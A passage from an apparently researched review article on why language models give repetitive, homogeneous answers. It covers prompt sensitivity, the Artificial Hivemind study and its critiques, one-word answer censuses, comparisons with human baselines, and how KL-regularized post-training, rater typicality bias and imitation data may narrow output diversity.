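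The account predicts that edits which move the hidden state further are riskier. In Qwen 1.5 4B, typing errors moved it most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then by replacing a few words with synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to typing errors splitting words into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Reordering the tokens also had more effect than substituting a synonym. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

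Even when the limit is high, the probability of the answer stays almost the same if the hidden state moves perpendicular to the gradient. A first-order approximation is also most accurate over short distances, and a distance of 70 may be too long. The prediction about typing errors may not hold for stronger models. Alkaeed cites a 2024 evaluation in which GPT-4's score on medical questions stayed about the same when misspellings changed three characters.

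Liu and Chu also tested the account by forcing the hidden states of two prompts to match at a chosen layer, which reduced prompt sensitivity. This supports the idea that wording affects the answer through the hidden state. It is weaker evidence that the distance between hidden states alone determines the size of the effect, because making them identical also removes differences in direction.

A shift in probabilities changes the model's answer only if another option becomes the most likely. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and another option 0.38, a tiny shift can reverse their order. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03, the ratio between them has to change by a factor of more than 30. Rewording should therefore matter most when the top options have similar probabilities. This may be why Gemma 2 switched between right and wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions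 but only 14% of the much easier ARC-Challenge questions.

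## How alike model outputs are on open-ended requests

A request such as "Write a metaphor about time" has many good answers, so it matters whether models keep giving the same few. *Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known attempt to measure this. Its researchers took real messages that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 open-ended queries, ones with several equally valid answers. About 58% of these involved creative writing and 15% brainstorming.

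The main tests used 100 of the queries. Three people rated each query, and the majority considered 89 open-ended. More than 70 models answered every query 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. For each model and query, the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers.

This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases among 25 models chosen as the largest or strongest in their families, and in about 70% of cases across the full list, which included many small models. Responses were only slightly more varied for queries that seemed to allow more answers. Similarity averaged 0.80 for queries where at least one rater thought more than 20 answers would be reasonable, and 0.84 for the rest.

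Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though models from one company probably share much of their training.

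The researchers also tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.0. This method adapts the cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence. Extreme repetition became less common, but they report that 81% of answer pairs still scored above 0.7 for similarity, and 61.2% scored above 0.8.

### The metaphor about time

The study's best-known example is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. It places each metaphor by its embedding, reduced to two numbers, and shows a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

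Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 9,000 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models, with 50 answers per model on each of 12 topics, including time. Reducing each embedding to two numbers, as a plot of this kind does, kept only 25% to 41% of the variation, so the plot hides most of the differences between answers. Three clustering methods found more than two groups on every topic. But the number of groups ranged from 4 to 52 depending on the topic, method and settings, so the clustering is little help in counting the ideas.

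In a more direct test that did not use the embeddings, Claude Fable 5 read almost all of the 750 metaphors about time and recorded what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% compared time to a river and 5.2% to a pickpocket, the second most common choice. The effective number of distinct comparisons in those 617 answers was 1.86.

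Schaeffer and colleagues also obtained 2,150 metaphors about time that 43 models wrote for the original study. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the correction makes the answers to this prompt look more repetitive, since one metaphor dominates.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the long tail matters because it shows that models can already produce other metaphors. But most of the tail came from five models that tended to answer with lists, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared as the only metaphor in an answer. The other ten models usually answered with a river metaphor.

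Time was also an unusually repetitive topic, so the example overstates how repetitive models usually are. It was the least varied of the twelve topics when Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from the same model, and the third least varied when they pooled all the models. In labelled samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 23% of those about nature.

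### How high a similarity score has to be

To show what a high similarity score meant, the original study also scored pairs of answers to different queries, which reached only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this baseline too easy to beat. For example, a description of a new religion has almost nothing in common with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same query share a subject, much of their vocabulary and often a format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ.

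They therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They took the original study's answers from 43 models and grouped them by idea in two ways. For 50 queries, they clustered the answers' embeddings. Pairs of answers from different clusters had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. For 15 queries, Claude Fable 5 labelled the ideas in the answers. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is thus weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

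An invented example shows why this makes averages hard to interpret. Suppose that pairs of answers with the same idea have an average similarity of 0.85 and pairs with different ideas have an average of 0.70. If a share s of all pairs have the same idea, the overall average is

0.70 + 0.15s

A model that never repeated an idea would score 0.70, and one that always repeated itself would score 0.85. An average of 0.80 would mean two-thirds of pairs shared an idea. But if a shared writing style raised every score by 0.03, the same average would mean fewer than half did.

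Some of the original effect remains under the stricter comparison, since answers to the same query are more alike than they would be if they all expressed different ideas. Under min-p sampling, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the 32% from clustering and 3.1 times the 20% from labelling. The size of the excess is uncertain because the 61.2% describes repeated answers from single models, while the stricter comparison pooled answers from many models. The original study may also have counted queries by their average similarity, as it did for ordinary sampling, rather than counting individual pairs.

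Newer models also repeat themselves. In the answers Schaeffer and colleagues collected, those from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, close to that in the original study.

Another measure in the original study has a similar problem. For each query, the researchers took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 from 25 models, and these came from about eight models on average. If every model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would be like a random draw, which would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time and so include about 22 of the 25. Eight is between these extremes, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

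### One-word answers

Asking for a single word avoids the problems with embeddings, because a researcher can check whether two answers match. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to recent releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of all replies. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies. Some categories were much more varied, such as virtues, where honesty led with 23%. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

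The demand for one word did not create this agreement, since oak still came first in 95% of the replies without it. Word frequency alone does not explain the agreement either. Parikh calculated that if the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the leading answer would have had an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%.

When models didn't give the most common answer, they often gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. Discarding the most obvious answer may therefore just produce the second most obvious one.

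Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were. An answer's score is roughly −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match it, so an answer that matches half of them scores 1 bit and one that matches a quarter scores 2 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Some of Phi-4's variety came from mistakes, such as naming a barometer as a type of weather. In a sample of 22 answers that no other model gave, 15 were valid.

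A model can also give the same answer every time and still differ from other models. In all eight runs, Claude Fable 5 named gouda when asked for a cheese and mango when asked for a fruit. Asking it again would not have produced another cheese, but someone consulting several models would have got an answer from it that the others didn't give.

Newer models are not clearly more or less conventional overall. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several fifth-generation Claude models were less conventional than earlier ones. When comparing only models of a similar tier, Parikh found no significant trend across the major companies.

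One-word prompts probably encourage typical answers more than story requests do, and they cannot show whether plots or arguments are alike. But they provide firm evidence of agreement between models without relying on an embedding model or a similarity threshold.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for repetition in longer creative work. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, so that the results would not depend on one way of asking. Sixteen open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then wrote 1.13 million poems from these prompts.

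Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other repeated wording was specific to particular models. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Using several models would reduce the repetition of "plea" and "twilight's hush" but would have little effect on "light".

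The models produced many different rhymes but used a small share of them very often. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed about 3,800 different words and used nearly 10,000 rhyming pairs. Yet the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model.

The equivalent figure for a collection of published human poems was 11.9%, but that comparison is unfair. The human poems covered a different mix of forms and topics, and editors had selected them for publication. The collection also had only 1,442 poems, compared with about 70,000 from each model. Even a popular rhyme has few chances to recur in a small collection, so the top 1% will tend to have a smaller share.

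Repetition also depended on the poem's form. Two haiku by the same model on the same topic shared an average of 16% of their distinct content words, while two couplets shared 8%. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models approach human variety on especially unusual prompts, and they advise users to make their requests specific. The advice is plausible, but they did not collect human poems for the same prompts, so they cannot show how close the models came to human variety.

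### Asking for more variety

Paraphrasing a request seems to change the ideas in the answers only slightly. In the paraphrase test in *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity between answers to different wordings of a request was only 0.04 lower than between answers to the same wording.

Asking for originality has more effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such prompts on their 15 models and twelve topics. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. Each of the five produced more variety than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons. The poet prompt raised a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings varied in, from 13.8 to 44.8.

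The evidence that the models produced more distinct ideas is weaker. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. But the share it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the effective number of ideas rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers.

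In Parikh's test of a similar request, 44 models named four different fruits when asked for any fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one. But 44% of the answers to the second request were durian and 34% were rambutan. A person who asks for an unusual fruit gets something less obvious than an apple, but most people who ask will get one of the same two fruits.

These results bear on who can reduce the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the original study as concluding that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". They object that the failure of one sampling method does not rule out easier remedies such as better prompts, which companies could add without any effort from users. Another version of the original study more cautiously calls sampling methods "an important part of the solution". The prompting results support the objection but do not show that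 prompts alone would be enough.

### Comparing models with people

People also repeat themselves and one another. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so many people in a group might also make that comparison. The original study collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online for three prompts, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

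Parikh compared models' answers with published research in which people listed members of a category, such as trees, using only the first item each person gave. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Oak was the first tree for 31% of people. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Countries were an exception, because the people were American students and 66% of them named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

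The people listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to give just one per response. Each model also answered several times, but this does not explain the gap. When Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

For longer answers, the closest comparison comes from *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* by Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026). They had 23 open-weight models answer each of 390 prompts 50 times. The prompts were in 13 languages and came from a public dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each one. The table compares the results of Davey, Adelöw and colleagues with those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Both teams used the same embedding model but different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little.

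| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, written by models | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, models expressing different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

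The fairest comparison, between different people and different models, gives a gap of 0.09. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where some small models wrote incoherent text that counted as varied.

The gap of 0.20 between different people and one model answering repeatedly indicates how much variety could be lost when many people consult the same model instead of one another. It does not show that a model repeats itself more than a person would, since researchers cannot ask someone the same question 50 times and get independent answers.

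Length could affect both comparisons, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the volunteers' averaged 585. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and different people barely changed. That gap also appeared when they used two other embedding models or a measure based on shared strings of letters. They did not report these checks for the comparison between different models and different people, so length or formatting could still explain part of that smaller gap.

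A properly matched human baseline would need many people to answer the same prompts as the models, with the same instructions and length limit. They would have to work independently, with enough supervision to prevent AI use. Researchers could then compare one answer per person with one answer per model, and the whole group's answers with repeated answers from a single model. Any count of distinct ideas would also need a correction for sample size, such as the one Wright and colleagues use.

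Human judges who don't know where each answer came from would also have to decide which answers share an idea. Embedding similarity is only a modest substitute. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 at predicting whether Claude Fable 5 would label two answers as the same idea. The judges should also rate quality, so that incoherent text doesn't count as original.

Whom to recruit for a human baseline depends on the concern. If the concern is that people will turn to models instead of thinking up their own ideas, a broad sample of the public would be suitable. If the concern is that models will replace professional poets, the baseline should come from those poets, whose writing may be much more varied than the public's.

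## Whether post-training causes the sameness

Language models repeat one another more than people do on most prompts where the two can be compared. Dhingra notes that many researchers blame post-training, especially safety training. If making a model helpful and safe necessarily narrows its answers, developers have to choose between safety and variety, but if particular data or settings cause the narrowing, developers can change those.

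### What the training aims for

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually has two goals. One is to raise the reward, a number that scores each answer. The other is to keep the model close to the version it started from, because a model trained on reward alone may drift into text that scores well but reads badly. For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability under the new model, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

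J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(π‖π_ref), which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.

The best possible π has a simple form. Collecting the terms inside one logarithm gives

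J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)])

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into probabilities that add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the previous line gives J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Training that worked perfectly would end there. For any two answers Z cancels, which leaves

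π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river nine times as often as to a thief. If both metaphors earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays at 9 to 1. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this, because the ratio no longer depends on β.

Suppose β is 0.1 and one metaphor scores 0.2 more than the other. The odds change by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds of the river over the thief fall to about 1.2 to 1 if the thief has the higher score, and rise to about 67 to 1 if the river does, in which case the thief appears less than 2% of the time.

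GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that these factors become enormous at the weak penalties developers often use. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. A gap that small could easily be scoring noise, but it would still eliminate the lower-scoring answer.

The version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference therefore concludes that the objective "by construction induces diversity collapse". A better training algorithm would not prevent the collapse, since it would only bring the model closer to π*, the optimal policy for that objective.

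This conclusion holds in common settings but not in all settings. With a stronger penalty and similar rewards, π* can spread probability over many answers. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves any imbalance in the starting model without adding to it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. According to the formula, equal rewards should preserve the starting ratio between the two numbers. This explains why 2 never caught up, but it may not explain why one number vanished. Chance could have contributed, because a number that happens to come up more often during training is also rewarded more often.

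### Changing the target

If the trouble lies in the target, one remedy is to choose a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and adjust the reward of every answer that reaches it:

R̄(y) = R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Here z is the good answer with the highest probability under the starting model. In the example with equal rewards, suppose that both metaphors score 1 and β is 0.1. The river's score stays at 1, while the thief's rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. This bonus multiplies the thief's odds by nine, which offsets the river's starting advantage of nine times the thief's probability. The same happens for every good answer, so π* gives them all equal probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

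On the number task, many runs with the adjusted reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still followed the required format. The results were less clear when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen chat model on messages from real users. The model gave an average of 4.0 distinct answers per prompt before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after training with two ordinary methods, and 4.1 and 4.6 after training with two versions of the adjusted reward. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the 4.6 stands out. Variety of meaning, measured by embeddings, fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with every method.

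The chat test also shows that the training target π* does not necessarily predict how a trained model will behave. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers, perhaps because it stopped long before reaching π*. The remedy gives a clumsy answer that just passes the threshold the same target probability as an excellent one, so it depends on a reward that can tell good answers from bad.

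### Raters' taste for familiar text

The formula leaves open where the rewards come from. Many come from people who compare answers, and psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after a prompting remedy for sameness, call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They represent it by splitting the reward into two parts:

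R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

R_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since a base model learns which text is common. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R_true(y)/β)

Two equally good answers would keep their starting probability ratio without the bias, but the bias raises that ratio to a power greater than 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a 9-to-1 ratio in favor of the river becomes 81 to 1, even though the thief is just as good. The effect resembles halving the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

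*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers that share a prompt and a correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, with an uncertainty of 0.07 each.

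These results are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The estimates use an average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot go directly into the exponent. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and if the familiar one is easier to understand, some of the preference for it reflects real quality.

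Developers increasingly replace human raters with model judges, which may have similar preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a judge's apparent preference for its own writing turned out to be a preference for any text it could easily predict. However, the paper also found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but does little to shift its judgements towards predictable writing. Post-training may therefore add little to a judge's existing bias towards predictable text.

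### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Preference training and reinforcement learning come late in post-training, so it matters how much variety a model has left when they begin. Karouzos and colleagues tracked how variety fell across 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave each version 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions on contested topics, and sampled 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between answers, calculated from embeddings.

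One of the 13 versions was the base model. Three were successive stages of Think, which reasons at length before answering, and three were stages of Instruct, which answers directly. Both lines first learned to imitate example answers, then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

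| Training line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different ways Think and Instruct lost variety to their training data. Think imitated about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO then reduced variety more in Instruct, which still had more of it.

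The comparison does not cleanly test the effect of the data, because Instruct started from Think after the imitation stage rather than from the base model. Instruct's broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost, which is encouraging for developers who want to use more sources. But Think and Instruct finished with almost the same amount of variety, so broader examples are unlikely to be enough if a later stage removes the variety they preserve.

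The Think models' loss of variety was in their weights and did not come from reasoning before they answered. When Karouzos and colleagues made the models answer directly, variety did not recover, apart from slight increases on stories and on a test of following instructions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 18%.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety, which shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy it, but they also improved much less than Think and Instruct. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and their stories were no better than the base model's. The type of reward also affected how much variety they kept. RL-Zero kept 99% when it was rewarded for following instructions and 88% when it was rewarded for code that passed tests.

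The reinforcement learning in this study had no KL penalty, so the formula for π* does not directly apply. Without a penalty, and with the same reward for every right answer, any mixture of right answers is optimal, whether varied or not. How much variety remains therefore depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) tracked an older model, Mistral 7B, through imitation and then DPO. It sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped answers that shared enough words. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 8.6 after imitation and to 8.0 after DPO. The paper calls DPO the main cause because the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But the average number of groups fell about as much at each stage, and the total loss of variety was far smaller than in Olmo 3. Different measures account for some of that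 gap, since grouping by shared words can count answers as different when they express the same idea in different words.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some loss of variety is an improvement, as when a model that gave six different answers to a sum, five of them wrong, stops giving the wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones.

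The result depended on the task. When models had to follow precise format instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers, so most of the loss was real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems, and less than 10% for another, where training had mostly removed mistakes.

Real narrowing makes repeated attempts less useful, even on maths. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's result on GSM8K by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers were also so alike that extra attempts added almost no information. A comparison at equal accuracy supports the second explanation. Two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, and the one with twice the variety among its correct answers gained 15% from taking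 the most common answer, while the other gained 7%.

Quality and variety conflict most sharply in stories, which have no correct answer to filter by. A judge model rated the stories of both Think and Instruct above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But among 16 stories written from the same prompt, the effective number with different meanings fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct, a loss of about 63%.

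Both figures need some caution. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a model for writing the same story again. A base model is also easy to beat in such comparisons. Some of its variety was probably just rambling, in which case the loss of worthwhile plots was smaller than 63%.

Answers to value-laden questions narrowed even more. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the models often converged on the misconception, so for every model, choosing the most common of 16 answers gave worse results than taking its single greedy answer. Instruct's answers on PRISM no longer tended to contradict one another, as Think's still did, which suggests that Instruct had lost variety in its positions as well as its phrasing.

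Comparing finished models cannot prove what narrowed their values, so in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) changed the training. They used questions about everyday decisions in which each option reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side.

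With imitation training, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In the versions trained on preferences, a weaker KL penalty led to a greater loss of this ability, as the formula would suggest. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view, and few were refusals to follow the instruction.

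This is direct evidence that one-sided training can narrow a model's values. It does not show how much ordinary post-training narrows them, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, while developers combine many objectives.

### Sameness in base models

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly exposes a sameness that the base model already has. They first gave the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* to two Olmo 3 and two Tülu 3 models at each stage of post-training. After imitation training alone, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7 on most queries. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only a little, and largely the same queries drew the most repetitive answers at every stage.

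Human raters' preference for familiar text cannot directly explain sameness that appears before any preference training. It may still contribute indirectly, because Olmo 3 was trained to imitate answers from models that had already been post-trained.

To test what a model can learn by imitation, Fortier and colleagues then trained a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. The trained model still favoured one comparison for four of these five topics. They then trained new copies with one extra metaphor per topic. The comparison in the extra metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of answers if it was already the model's most common one, but in 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. Adding a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48% of the model's metaphors about time still involved a river.

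They conclude that imitation data can amplify a base model's preferences but not introduce new ones. This is too strong, because in their follow-up the model learned the food metaphor for time when the training data repeated it five to seven times. Commercial imitation data contains millions of examples, often written by a handful of models, so a favourite phrase could easily recur that often.

Base models can give similar answers even without post-training. When Fortier and colleagues gave the Llama 3.1 base model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", its comparisons varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same addition, 85% of Olmo 3's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3's compared time to a thief.

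A base model can produce both varied and repetitive answers, depending on the kind of text it is continuing. On this account, post-training keeps the model in the voice of a helpful assistant, which tends to be repetitive. Post-training would still be a cause of the sameness that users see, even if the base model could already give the same repetitive answers.

It is less clear where the assistant's habits come from. Recent base models learn from web pages that include many chatbot replies, so a cheerful greeting may lead them to imitate earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to become repetitive. They did not examine the base models' training data, and they tested only one kind of writing on five topics. Their study is good evidence that a model can be repetitive before its own post-training, but it does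 not rule out that the repetition began in another model's post-training.

### Models that vary too much

Most of this research treats the base model's variety as the standard. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people instead. Let C be the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Their measure is the ratio

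R = C(model) / C(people)

If people split evenly between yes and no, C is 0.5. A model that says yes 80% of the time has a C of 0.68, so the ratio of the model's C to people's C is 1.36. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

The researchers tested four small, post-trained Gemma and Qwen models. When the models answered three large opinion surveys on behalf of particular demographic groups, three of the four were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For programming tasks, the researchers compared the structure of programs because exact matches are rare. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with typical ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

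Some of the extra variety may have been worthless. The human programs had all passed the task's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so different mistakes would have counted as variety. The result still contradicts the idea that post-training always leaves a model too uniform.

Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. For the model that began closest to the human level, the ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it fell back towards 1.

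Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from that of the people it imitates:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people‖model)

As the model's probabilities approach the human ones, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the difference in variety must too. Imitation does not inherently reduce variety; the model takes on the variety of whatever it imitates, which fits the steep loss in Think after it learned from only two models. But a model can match the amount of variety in human answers without matching the answers themselves. If it answers yes 80% of the time and 80% of people answer no, the ratio is still exactly 1.

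### Whether safety data is to blame

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without safety data, so they do not show that safety data causes the sameness. The evidence cited for this claim often compares models that differ in more than safety data. Padmakumar and He, for example, compared InstructGPT with the base model GPT-3, but human feedback had taught InstructGPT to be helpful as well as harmless.

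Narrowing also occurs without safety data. The model that learned to pick 1 or 2 collapsed even though its task involved nothing dangerous. On GSM8K, where the reward was for correct sums, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of Instruct's answers by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. The DPO stage in *The Alignment Tax* used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, not for refusing harmful requests.

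Safety training might make stories blander, because a model uses the same weights for every prompt and training on one subject can affect others. Dierking and colleagues' models, for example, applied their new values to work and family. In theory, safety training could leave creative writing unchanged, because the formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, so a penalty for explaining how to build a bomb doesn't change the odds of a river against a thief. Someone would have to measure the size of any effect on stories.

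*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) offers the most suggestive evidence. It collected 20,000 stories from four models made by different developers. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 post-training stories, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. Many of the others were fan fiction about copyrighted characters or had adult content. The researchers speculate that training steers models away from such material, which would leave gentle stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest choice.

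The data are compatible with this idea. The share of stories with one of the 11 words rose from 3.0% in the imitation data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, had the highest share of any source, at 22.8%. But that is only about 23 of its 101 stories, and an instruction-following dataset had a share of 20.4% among 1,650 stories. Hamilton and Mimno leave testing their idea to future work.

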